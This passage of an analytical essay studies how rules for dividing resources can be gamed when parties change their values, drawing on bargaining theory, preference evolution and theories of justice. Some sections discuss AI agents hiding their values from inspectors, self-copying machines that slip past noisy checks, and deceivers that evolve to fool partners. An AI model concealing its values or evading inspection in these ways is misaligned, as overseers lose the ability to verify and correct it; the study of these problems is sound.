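Delegates raise a similar problem because a principal can change a delegate's contract after the rival has made an offer. Suppose the delegate's minimum is 40 and the rival offers 10. The principal and delegate would both rather share 10 than get nothing, so they can agree on a new contract and accept. A rival who expects this has no reason to offer 40. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains that the contract has no strategic effect if renegotiation is easy.

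They show that a tough contract can survive if the principal can't see the rival's offer. Suppose the delegate has agreed to pay the principal 38 units if there is a deal and keep the rest. An offer of 40 leaves the delegate with 2, while an offer of 10 would leave the delegate 28 short, so the delegate refuses anything much below 40. If the delegate reports an offer of 10 and asks to pay only 5, the principal can't tell whether the report is true, because a delegate offered 40 would like to make the same request. If the principal turns down all such requests, the rival has to offer about 40.

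A designer who wants to weaken tough delegates could therefore show every offer to the principals, who would then be free to renegotiate. But hiding offers from principals doesn't always preserve a commitment. In an example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and the contract loses its effect even if the principal sees nothing.

Other obstacles to renegotiation can have the same effect. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite a model by Dewatripont in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union to keep a competitor out of its market. By the time they can renegotiate, the firm has learned something the union doesn't know, so the contract may still deter the competitor. In Bester and Sákovics's *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, a seller's intermediary can interrupt talks with the buyer to renegotiate its contract with the seller. The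 resulting delay preserves part of the benefit of delegation. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains by using an intermediary.

A principal might also announce one contract and secretly replace it before the delegates act. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, found that the announcement can still influence the rival, depending on how the delegates' actions affect each other's best choices and whether the rival's actions directly help or harm the principal.

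### Updates, instalments and reopening

A designer could start by inspecting the software updates each party declares it has scheduled. The rule then divides resources using the values each party will have after its updates. If an update would restore a party's original values, the party receives the share those values would have won. This method catches declared plans, but it can miss a hidden virus or a stored copy. Also, no one can fully predict the values of a system that keeps learning.

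Handing out shares in instalments doesn't require the designer to find the plan in advance. Suppose a party would get 0.2 of the resources with its original values and 0.5 with new ones, and spends 30 per cent of what it has on its original goal while it holds the new values. The designer hands out the resources either all at once or in ten equal yearly instalments, each divided according to the parties' values at the time. The party spends its share of each instalment before the next one arrives, unless it changes back first. The table shows how much of the resources serves its original goal.

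| | One payment | Ten instalments |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its original values** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Changes permanently** | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Changes back after the first payment** | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| **Changes back after the last payment** | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| **Changes before every payment and back after it** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one payment, changing back gains the party 0.3. With ten, a party that changes back after the first receives one payment at the higher rate and nine at its honest rate. If *s* is the honest share, *s′* the share won by changing and *n* the number of instalments, its gain is

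$$\frac{s' - s}{n}$$

or 0.03 in this example. Waiting until the last payment is worse than never changing, because the party has spent most of the earlier payments on its new goals.

As the last row of the table shows, a party that can switch values easily could get around this by holding the new ones for only a few minutes each year. The designer therefore has to check values on unannounced dates between payments. Even then, instalments only reduce the reward for changing back. If the party kept half its spending on its original goal, a permanent change would still be worth 0.25 under instalments. They also do little against a delegate who hands every payment to the principal, because the principal can spend the money on its original goal straight away.

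The third remedy is to reopen the division after a reversal. If the party only has to return the excess, it keeps its honest share of 0.2 when caught and 0.5 when not, so it loses nothing by trying. If it forfeits everything when caught, it no longer gains anything on average once the chance of being caught reaches 60 per cent, because its expected share is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as its honest share.

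Such a harsh penalty would also hit parties that change their minds for ordinary reasons. A herder who comes to love woodland and goes back to preferring meadows ten years later may not have planned either change. A designer could limit reopening to the first few years, but a patient party would wait until those years had passed. Reopening the division for every change, whichever party it favoured, would let parties use new values to demand a larger share at any time.

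The best remedy depends partly on what the parties are dividing. Instalments suit a steady supply, such as harvests or computer time. Reopening the division may work better for land that stays intact, because it is easier to take back. Neither remedy helps much once a spacecraft has left for another galaxy, or once a party has become strong enough to refuse to return anything. For such cases, the designer has to rely on inspecting the parties' values and update plans beforehand.

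### Reading an AI's values

All three remedies require someone to find out what a party wants, often more than once. This is easy when the party is a bidding program that stores its valuation as a list of numbers. A language model's values are harder to find out, and negotiation experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that its behaviour can be a poor guide to them.

In the sales simulated by Jeon and colleagues, desperate and competitive buyers paid almost the same prices, so an inspector who saw only the prices could hardly have told the two kinds of buyer apart. Inferring an agent's priorities from the terms of a deal is also unreliable, because in the experiment by Cosentino and colleagues the terms depended more on the opening offers than on the agents' priorities. An inspector cannot rely on what agents say either, since they may present flexible preferences as fixed limits, especially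 when their user is present.

These experiments show that inspecting a model without its instructions isn't enough because, as Manoranjan and Gaikwad found, a role description can outweigh the payoffs. A principal can add or delete such a description in seconds, so an inspector would have to check the instructions an agent is using and recheck them before each payment. The experiments observed agents in negotiations, so they don't show how much an inspector could learn by examining a model's internal workings.

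## Which values spread when success selects them

Values can also drift towards whatever wins a larger share without anyone planning it. Suppose people meet in pairs every year and divide ten regions by a rule that adds up normalised satisfaction. Most of them value all ten regions equally, but a few don't care about the tenth. When one of these few is paired with an ordinary person, they get nine regions, whereas two ordinary people get five each. If people with more land raise more children or attract more imitators, indifference to the tenth region will spread. Once everyone is indifferent, each pair splits the land evenly again, and nobody is left who values the tenth region. An inspector would find no scheme, because nobody lied, edited their own goals or hired a delegate.

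The process can also happen under truthful rules, because selection depends on how much land or money a set of values brings in, regardless of what those winnings are worth by the original values. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, one party could nearly double its cake by broadening its taste, although it originally had no use for the extra. If cake helps its owners multiply, the broader taste will spread.

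### From preferences to payoffs and back

Economists study such cases with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines material success, and success determines which preferences become more common (Wang and Wu, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, 2026).

When bargainers divide 100 units of grain by the Nash rule and can see each other's breakdown values (the amount each considers as good as no deal), their preferences affect how much each gets. Someone with a breakdown value of 40 gets 70 units against someone with a value of 0. The material payoff is the grain itself, so a bargainer's feelings about a breakdown matter only through their effect on the deal. Preferences that earn more grain then spread. If nearly everyone has a breakdown value of 0, they get 50 units from each other,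 while a rare newcomer with a value of 40 gets 70 from almost every meeting, so higher values become more common. Once they do, 40 may no longer be the most successful value.

A population is stable if a small group of newcomers with other values can't do better than the people already there. In the grain example, a population where everyone has a breakdown value of 50 is stable. A newcomer with a value of 40 would get only 45 units, and one with a value of 60 would never reach a deal.

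Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, found that selection leads to moderate toughness under a class of bargaining procedures, provided opponents can see how tough a bargainer is. They suggest that this may explain two biases that psychologists have found in negotiators. People demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and they tend to think a fair settlement is one that favours them.

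Selection can also settle on a much more wasteful mix. Suppose a fifth of the population are mild bargainers, with a breakdown value of 10, and the rest are tough, with a value of 90. Two mild bargainers get 50 each, a tough one gets 90 from a mild one, and two tough ones never agree. Both types average 18 units, so neither spreads at the other's expense, and 64 per cent of meetings end without a deal. A newcomer with any other breakdown value would do worse. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) found that tough behaviour also survives in a two-stage game where both sides make demands, and that it can waste almost everything the parties have to divide.

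Poulsen found that selection in the ultimatum game eliminates tough responders unless the proposer can see that they are committed to refusing low offers. If proposers can't tell responders apart, tough and soft responders receive the same offers, but the tough ones reject some of them and get nothing.

The procedure for dividing resources therefore helps determine which values the parties bring to it. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, studied this for one buyer and one seller. In their model, bargaining leads negotiators to value the goods differently than they would outside the negotiation.

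### Visible and hidden values

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) examined how much these results depend on people seeing each other's preferences. In their model, any preferences can arise. People observe a partner's preferences with some fixed probability, and otherwise know only how common each type is. Only efficient outcomes can be stable if people always observe their partners' preferences, but if they never do, selection favours those who pursue only their own material payoff.

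For example, suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Newcomers who want to cooperate only with each other join a population of defectors and make up a tenth of it. If preferences are visible, the newcomers earn 1 from defectors and 3 from each other, for an average of 1.2, while the defectors average 1. If preferences are hidden, the newcomers can't recognize each other. If they cooperated with everyone, they would average 0.3 and the defectors would average 1.4.

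Game theorists call the newcomers' trick a secret handshake. It would also break up the wasteful mix of grain bargainers, because newcomers could demand 90 from everyone else and split the grain evenly among themselves.

Intermediate cases are less clear-cut. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, give an example like the one above in which even the smallest chance of recognising a partner's preferences stops mutual defection from being stable. They also extend the model to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, where efficiency does little to determine who gets what. Suppose landlords always demand 90 per cent of a harvest and tenants always demand 10 per cent. Nothing is wasted, and anyone who alone demanded more or less would be worse off. Tu and Juang's results for two populations imply that this division is stable whether or not people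 can see each other's preferences.

### Mimics and deceivers

Robson and Samuelson objected in 2011 to the assumption, used so far, that nobody can fake their preferences. People may read each other's feelings from tightened lips or a flash of the eyes, but those signals evolved too. Once cooperators have a recognisable look, a defector who copies it can earn 5 from each of them. The look then stops identifying cooperators, who may develop a new one that defectors can also copy.

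In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) took up part of this challenge by letting deception evolve alongside preferences. Each person in their model has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. A higher level directly reduces fitness but gives a chance of fooling less sophisticated partners. A successful deceiver sees the partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do.

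They proved that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if deception is easy and has a low cost. But an efficient outcome may not be stable. In games where people can punish a partner, it is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. They define this as the smallest ratio, among the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of fooling someone at the lowest level.

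A player who defects on a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If a sophisticated player gives up 0.5 and fools a partner half the time, the effective cost of deception is 1, which is less than that gain, so cooperation is unstable. Since no other outcome is efficient, no mix of types in this game is stable. If better inspection meant that deceivers succeeded only a fifth of the time, the effective cost would rise to 2.5 and cooperation could last. A designer who checks values may not need to catch every deceiver, as long as deception loses more on average than it gains.

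Letting people choose their partners also changes which values spread. Wang and Wu found that purely selfish people can lose out because they get stuck in wasteful arrangements. People who care only about the total payoff may accept a poor share of it. Even when preferences are hidden, people do well if they get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind and maximise the joint payoff when they do. If finding a new partner is easy, as this result assumes, success may select for values that give no weight to outsiders, which could make it harder for groups to divide resources later.

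### An AI that cannot defect

People might avoid the problem of mimics by acting through software whose restrictions others can see. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a population that plays the same game of cooperation and defection through AI agents. Each user chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one that can also defect. A selfish user can adopt the moral AI too, but then cannot defect.

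The population contains selfish people and conditional cooperators, who get a bonus *b* from mutual cooperation on top of the material payoff. Write *R* for the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if their share of the population is at least

$$\frac{P-S}{R+b-T+P-S}$$

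With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a bonus of 3, this threshold is 1/2. If a partner cooperates with probability *q*, a conditional cooperator gets 6*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when *q* is at least 1/2. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1, so selfish people and conditional cooperators do equally well and neither group grows.

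The moral AI makes cooperation possible with fewer conditional cooperators, because they will cooperate with a partner who they can see is unable to defect. If *x* is their share of the population, the first person to adopt the moral AI can expect 6*x* instead of 1. Adoption therefore starts when *x* exceeds

$$\frac{P-S}{R+b-S}$$

which is 1/6 here. But selfish people can also see which partners are unable to defect, and they earn 5 from each of them. The table shows the material payoffs in Ao and Wu's model, leaving out the bonus.

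| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| **30%** | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| **20%** | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| **16.7%** | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40 per cent, everyone earns more on average than they would without the AI, but selfish people gain the most, so selfishness spreads. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer partners reward users of the moral AI and more exploit them, so adoption falls. The process stops at 1/6, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone earns 1 again. Without the AI, selection could never have moved the share of conditional cooperators from above 1/2 to below it.

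Making the restriction harder to see slows adoption of the moral AI, which protects conditional cooperators. If partners notice the restriction only half the time, adoption stops when conditional cooperators make up 1/3 of the population. Weakening the restriction slightly has the opposite effect. If users regain the option to defect 10 per cent of the time, the moral AI becomes slightly more attractive, and adoption continues until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5 per cent of the population.

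The outcome can be much better if users can refuse a partner after seeing the partner's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses anyone who hasn't. Selfish people must then adopt it to find partners, everyone earns 3, and selection stops. But other equilibria still favour selfish people. Suppose refusing leaves both sides with 0.5, a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators who all use the moral AI, and selfish people use the unconstrained one. The conditional cooperators refuse nine partners out of ten and average 0.75, while the selfish people mostly meet each other and average 0.95. Ao and Wu found no equilibrium in which conditional cooperators earn more than selfish people, so a right to refuse can at best stop the conditional cooperators' decline.

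Another assumption in the model is that preferences spread only through material success. Parents, schools and laws shape people's values too, and companies may replace an AI product long before a population's preferences have changed much.

### Machines that copy themselves

Software may also be subject to selection, and much faster than people are. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which firms buy machines and electricity, and each machine's software determines how many copies of the machine, including the software, it makes before it makes goods for people. An efficient machine makes one replacement and uses the rest of its output for goods. Occasionally, a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy.

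If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then have no reason to give such machines enough electricity to spread, and the efficient economy can be stable.

Now suppose buyers see only a noisy count of how many copies a machine has made. The count may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with the probability falling linearly from a peak at zero error to nothing at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies on average has only a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a count too high to have come from an efficient machine. Even if buyers destroyed its copies whenever that happened, its numbers would grow by about 0.5 per cent per generation, or 140-fold over 1,000 generations.

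Ely and Szentes proved that some slightly greedy machine can always spread in this way, however small the errors are. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Each machine then gets just enough electricity to replace itself, so a greedier one can't make extra copies.

This result depends on the assumption that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would give itself away 5 per cent of the time. If buyers destroyed the copies, its numbers would shrink by about 4 per cent per generation. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the efficient economy would take to collapse, and it doesn't account for people who notice the trend and rewrite the software.

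### Values that only seek growth

A patient agent can try to avoid being outcompeted without changing its values, by behaving like its most successful rivals and using its winnings later. Suppose two agents start with equal resources that grow by 5 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends enough on its goals to cut its growth to 4 per cent, the first will have about 72 per cent of their combined resources after a century. If the second also reinvests everything for that century, it will still have half to spend on its goals.

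In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument that Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can do everything the rival does until the end, when the utilitarian makes happy lives instead of paperclips.

Carlsmith worries about rivals with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a rival might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. Even a paperclip maximiser would rather not do that, so it and the utilitarian could agree to slow down. The locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn galaxies. If the utilitarian did the same, it would destroy the resources it hoped to use.

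Copying can also fail in more ordinary ways. An agent that refuses to lie, or that has fragile humans to protect, can't use every strategy available to its rivals. Patience also requires an agent to keep the same values while it grows and builds successors. Carlsmith points out that a rival that doesn't care what its successors want doesn't have to spend resources checking them.

Copying a rival's behaviour is also not enough when others can read an agent's values, for example when the rule for dividing resources verifies them. A patient agent would then have to adopt the winning values or appoint a delegate who holds them.

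The damage locust-like values would do depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that it is at perhaps 80 per cent, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel confident about space warfare. He also thinks a world of locusts might keep some things of value, such as consciousness, if every sufficiently intelligent agent turns out to be conscious.

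Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locust-like values from taking hold. He finds this frightening, because whoever had that much control could use it to impose tyranny or stagnation. A ban on locust-like values would also be difficult to enforce without reading agents' values, since a patient agent perfectly imitating a locust would look just like one until it stopped to use what it had won.

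## Whether a cultivated taste should earn a larger share

Even a designer who knew every agent's values would have to decide which values should earn an agent a larger share. Political philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mainly using the example of someone who is miserable without old claret and plovers' eggs while others are content with plain food.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) raised the example against the philosopher John Rawls in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. Rawls judges how well off people are by their primary goods, the things they need whatever they want from life, such as liberty, opportunity and income. By that measure, someone satisfied with water and soy flour is no better off than someone desperate for claret and plovers' eggs if both have the same income. In case this seemed facetious, Arrow added a haemophiliac who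 needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If an equal income doesn't make the haemophiliac equally well off, Rawls has to count health as a primary good and decide how much wealth makes up for poor health, which brings back the problem of comparing people's satisfaction.

Most people would pay for the treatment but not for the claret. Philosophers disagree about why, and their reasons lead to different answers about who else should get more.

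### What equal welfare would pay for

One rule is to divide resources so that everyone has the same level of welfare, meaning enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) describes two men, Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a £2 hamburger. Steve gets 10 units from a £10 steak and only 1 from a hamburger. Harry can therefore buy 50 units and Steve only 10. Making them equal requires giving Steve £16.67 of their combined £20, which leaves each with about 16.7 units (if they can buy part of a meal).

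Steve used to have Harry's taste and deliberately gave it up. If he had kept it, an equal split of the money would have brought him 50 units. He now has 16.7 units judged by his new taste, and his steaks are worth only about 1.7 judged by his old one, so he has lost by either standard. Kaplow points out in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (2006) that most writers on the subject never explain why anyone would want such a taste. Even if welfare is kept fully equal, someone who develops an expensive taste is at best no worse off than before. Steve does worse than that because only one other person shares the cost of his steaks.

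The incentive is much stronger if people don't have to spend the money on the taste that earned it. If Steve had kept his love of hamburgers and sent a delegate who loves steak, he could have spent the £16.67 on hamburgers worth 83 units. He could have done the same by changing his taste, collecting the money and changing back.

Four claimants each need expensive food to be as content as other people are with plain food. A schemer acquired the taste to get more money. Louis, a character invented by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, acquired it because he thought it would make his life better. A son has it because his parents served claret and plovers' eggs throughout his childhood. A new mind has it because its maker built it in. A rule of equal welfare would give all four a larger share, because shares under that rule depend only on how content people are.

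### Responsibility for one's ends

Rawls would not give people a larger share for having expensive tastes. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, quotes a 1982 essay in which Rawls argues that citizens help to form their own final ends. According to Rawls, anyone who wants society to pay for expensive tastes has to show that it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for their preferences, and he thinks that arguing this amounts to treating citizens as "passive carriers of desires". In his view, people with expensive tastes could have chosen otherwise, so others may leave them to bear the consequences of their lack of foresight or self-discipline.

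That explains refusing a larger share to Louis or the schemer better than it explains refusing one to the son, who had no chance to show foresight at the age of four. Rawls could reply that an adult can revise the tastes he grew up with. This reply applies to the new mind only if its maker left it able to revise its tastes.

Cohen finds Rawls's position on expensive tastes hard to reconcile with what Rawls wrote about effort. Rawls declined to reward hard work as such because people's willingness to work depends partly on their natural abilities and circumstances, and nobody can separate that part from the rest. Cohen asks why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, while people who are partly responsible for an expensive taste should bear its full cost.

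### Tastes that people identify with

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, starts with a wealthy father writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third is a poet with humble needs, a fourth is a would-be politician who needs money to do good, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants his children to be equal in welfare, he has to leave the playboy more than the poet. Dworkin thinks most people would accept a larger share for the blind child but not for the playboy, with the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between.

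Dworkin's argument against paying for expensive tastes is that we must first define a fair share. He imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources and enjoy their lives about equally. Jack thinks any busy life is valuable, while Jill has such high standards that she rates her own life as a near failure. Taking money from Jack to improve Jill's rating would be absurd, because they differ in their beliefs about life, not in how their lives are going. For Dworkin, what matters for equality is what people can reasonably regret, and nobody can reasonably regret not having more than a fair share. The definition of a fair share therefore can't depend on how successful people think their lives are. Louis's request fails because he is asking for more than his fair share.

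Cohen replies that this doesn't rule out welfare as the measure. One could define fair shares as those that give everyone the same opportunity for welfare, and Louis would still be asking for too much.

Dworkin would compensate people for their circumstances, which include their physical and mental powers, but not for their tastes and ambitions, which he regards as part of the person. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes his view that a distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". He makes an exception for cravings, which are tastes that a person wishes he didn't have because they get in the way of the life he wants, and treats them as handicaps.

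On this view, the schemer and Louis get nothing extra, and the son gets help only if he wishes he could be rid of his taste. The new mind's claim would depend on the same wish, so a maker who wanted the mind to qualify could give it both an expensive taste and a sincere wish to be rid of it.

Cohen thinks Dworkin's test picks out the wrong people. Some addicts never reflect on their cravings enough to wish them away, and it seems unfair to refuse them help for that reason. A lover of rare music may also suffer because concerts are expensive, and regret the price without wanting to love music less. Cohen also suspects that Dworkin would be less sympathetic to someone with a musical craving if a wise teacher had warned that person not to develop it. If so, it matters whether people chose their tastes as well as whether they dislike having them.

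### Choice and bad luck

The philosopher Richard Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare. In Cohen's account, this allows differences in welfare that reflect people's own choices. Someone who gambles and loses has no claim to compensation, and neither does someone who gives up comfort for an ideal. Louis has no claim under Arneson's principle because he gave up an opportunity that others kept. The son and the new mind do have a claim, since they never had that opportunity.

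Cohen agrees with Arneson about all four claimants but thinks that welfare is too narrow a measure. He describes a man whose legs are paralysed but who finds happiness easily. An egalitarian would still give him a wheelchair. The man can also move his arms better than most people, but he suffers severe pain afterwards. An egalitarian would pay for expensive medicine to treat the pain too, although his arms lack neither strength nor skill. Cohen therefore proposes equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare. His proposal would compensate people for disadvantages that don't reflect their choices.

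Cohen's view differs from Dworkin's when someone didn't choose a taste but doesn't mind having it. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and he can't help hating fishing. By Dworkin's standard they are equal, since Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

Cohen would give people more money for some cultivated tastes, as he would for Jude, another of Dworkin's characters. Jude once needed very little money to be as happy as other people, but he read Hemingway and developed a desire to watch bullfights. He now needs more than before, though still less than everyone else. According to Cohen, Arneson's principle would keep Jude poor because he chose his new taste, while Dworkin's would give him a full equal share. Cohen would give him the money to travel to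 Spain but expects him to accept somewhat less than an equal income. On Cohen's view, someone who cultivates a taste can therefore receive a larger share than before, as long as they don't end up ahead of others in both money and welfare.

Thomas Scanlon raised the harder case of a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty. He didn't choose the religion, but it would be odd to compensate him for guilt that he thinks he ought to feel. Cohen responded by adding the condition that the person would choose to be free of the disadvantage. A believer may still ask for help with a monument his god requires if it just happens to be expensive, but not if his god requires it because it is expensive.

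The schemer resembles this second believer, since claret's high cost attracted her to it. But if her taste has really changed, she may now wish claret were cheaper as sincerely as Louis does. Anyone who refuses her a larger share on this ground has to consider what she wanted when she changed her taste.

### Cohen's later view

Cohen changed his position in a 2004 essay, which Knight discusses in detail. First, Cohen made clear that a person's claim to a larger share depends on whether they are responsible for their taste being expensive, not just for having it. Suppose steaks and hamburgers both cost £2 when Steve chose to cultivate a taste for steak, and he couldn't have foreseen that steak would rise to £10. He chose the taste, but its price is bad luck, so he has a claim.

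Second, Cohen separated brute tastes from judgmental ones. His taste for Diet Coke is brute because he doesn't think the drink is especially worth liking. A judgmental taste rests on a belief that its object is valuable, as a love of difficult music might. Cohen came to think that people should be compensated for expensive judgmental tastes, even ones they chose to develop, because it is unreasonable to expect people to act against their own judgment of what is valuable. Dworkin refuses compensation for tastes that people identify with, but Cohen now saw that identification as a reason to compensate them.

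The table shows which claimants would get a larger share. None of these philosophers was discussing manufactured minds, so the answers for the new mind extend their principles.

| | Schemer | Louis | Son | New mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal welfare** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Rawls** | no | no | no | no |
| **Dworkin** | no | no | only if he wishes he lacked the taste | only if it wishes it lacked the taste |
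| **Arneson** | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Cohen in 1989** | no | no | yes, if he can't easily unlearn it | yes, if nobody can easily remove it |
| **Cohen in 2004** | no | yes, if he judges claret worth the trouble | yes, if he values the taste or is stuck with it | yes, on the same terms |

Knight doubts that Cohen's later view can refuse many people a larger share. Someone who deliberately learns to like Diet Coke must have a reason, and that reason involves a judgment of value. Even someone who tries it out of curiosity thinks finding out is worthwhile. If every such judgment excuses the chooser, Cohen's view would compensate people for nearly every expensive taste. Dworkin had already described Cohen's earlier view as "equality of welfare under a different name", arguing that people choose their tastes because of other tastes they didn't choose.

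The objection also makes it harder to justify refusing the schemer a larger share. Cohen excludes people who welcome the expense of their tastes, but a schemer might welcome it because she wants the extra money for famine relief, and few value judgments are deeper than that. A better reason to refuse her is that famine relief deserves the same support whether or not she has learned to like claret. If the cause deserves more money, she can argue for it directly.

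### When someone else chose the taste

Giving extra resources to the son doesn't reward his parents unless they share his dinner, but giving resources to a new mind may well reward its maker. Suppose the herder and the forester are dividing 100 acres equally, and the forester builds a mind that suffers terribly unless it has 40 acres of woodland. If the rule sets aside 40 acres for the mind and splits the rest, the herder and the forester each get 30 acres instead of 50, but the mind's 40 acres become the woodland the forester wanted all along.

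The mind chose nothing, so on Cohen's view it has a claim. But its claim doesn't settle whose share the land should come from. If the 40 acres come out of the forester's half, the mind gets its woodland and the herder keeps 50 acres. This works even if the forester didn't intend to gain, so nobody has to investigate the forester's motives. It fails if the mind needs more land than its maker has. A mind that needed 60 acres would use up the forester's whole half and still be 10 acres short.

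Editing the mind's values might be much cheaper than housing it. Cohen holds that someone who can overcome an unchosen disadvantage is entitled to help with overcoming it, and to compensation for the disadvantage itself only if that would cost less. This could reduce a claim on 40 acres to a claim on a few minutes of an engineer's time. The mind might object that the edit would destroy what it cares about most. Cohen has some sympathy with such objections, since he would consider funding a concert hall even for music lovers who had refused free therapy to cure them of their taste, but in this case the mind's maker decided how strongly it would object.

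### Whether a division rule could tell the cases apart

If the schemer and Louis now love claret equally, their current values can't be used to tell them apart. Cohen imagines two people with the same expensive and incurable interest, one who chose to develop it knowing what it would cost and one who acquired it unawares. He favours the second, but a rule could do so only with information about their histories. Scanlon denies that the origin of an interest affects its claim. He would compare how important the interests are, and on his view a decent diet matters more than a monument, however much the builder wants the monument. A rule based on this view needs a ranking of interests instead of a history, but under it the son's request for claret would fail along with the schemer's.

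For software, a record of edits might show when a taste changed and who ordered the change. This could distinguish the son and the new mind from Louis and the schemer, unless the schemer paid someone else to implant her taste. The record could also show the price at the time and what the party knew about it. Cohen treats choice as a matter of degree, so the more relevant information people had, the less they can complain about the result. A rule could likewise reduce compensation more for parties who knew more.

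Motives are harder to record. Applying Arneson's principle or Cohen's earlier view doesn't require knowing them, because under both, anyone who knowingly chose an expensive taste gets no larger share for it. Applying Cohen's later view requires distinguishing a sincere connoisseur from someone who became one for the money, which gives the schemer a reason to imitate Louis. Investigating people's states of mind could also be intolerably intrusive. Cohen jokes about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy today.

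A designer could discourage some schemers without knowing their motives by paying in kind. If Steve's delegate receives £16.67 worth of steak instead of cash, and nobody can resell it, a principal who prefers hamburgers gets less than 2 units of welfare from it. That removes the reward for sending the delegate, while a sincere steak lover loses nothing. This doesn't work against the forester, because the new mind needs woodland, which its maker also wants.

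Even if expensive tastes earned no larger share, a party could still profit from changing its values in other ways. In the example of the ten regions, B gained land by losing interest in one region and so needing less to be fully satisfied. This is more like learning to live on beans than acquiring a taste for claret. Kaplow notes that a utilitarian rule can penalise expensive tastes and encourage people to develop cheap ones. Rawls's complaint about a lack of self-discipline hardly applies to B, but Cohen's distinction between choice and luck still does, because A lost land through a choice that B made.

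## Equal entitlements that ignore values

A designer could avoid judging tastes by giving every party the same entitlement, whatever it wants. Louis would get nothing extra for loving claret, and neither would the schemer, so nobody would have to work out which of them was sincere. The entitlement might be an equal share of every resource, with or without the right to trade it, or a budget to spend.

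### Equal slices

Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) treats equal division as the obvious choice when there is only one good and the divider ignores how intensely people want it. With several goods, an equal split can waste value that trading would have added. In the two-region example, A and B would each get half of X and half of Y, worth 0.5 to each, for a total of 1.0. The equal-income market gave A 0.667 and B 0.5, for a total of 1.167. A could have gained the missing 0.167 by trading its half of Y for more of X.

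The waste grows as the number of parties increases and their values diverge. If a hundred parties each cared about a different galaxy, giving each party an equal share of every galaxy would give it only 1 per cent of what it wanted, even though every party could have had all of the galaxy it cared about.

In return, no party can gain by changing its values, because the slices stay the same. But this protection weakens if the parties may trade afterwards. A gains by trading its half of Y for more than 1/8 of X, and B gains if it gives less than 1/3 of X for that half. If B gives 1/3, they reach the market's division, and A gets the whole benefit of the trade. If B gives 1/8, they reach the division that B won in the market by moving its values close to A's. The table gives the results by the parties' original values.

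| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal slices, no trade** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Equal slices, Y trades for 1/3 of X** | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.167 |
| **Equal slices, Y trades for 1/8 of X** | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| **Equal budgets, both keep their values** | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.167 |
| **Equal budgets, B changes its values** | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

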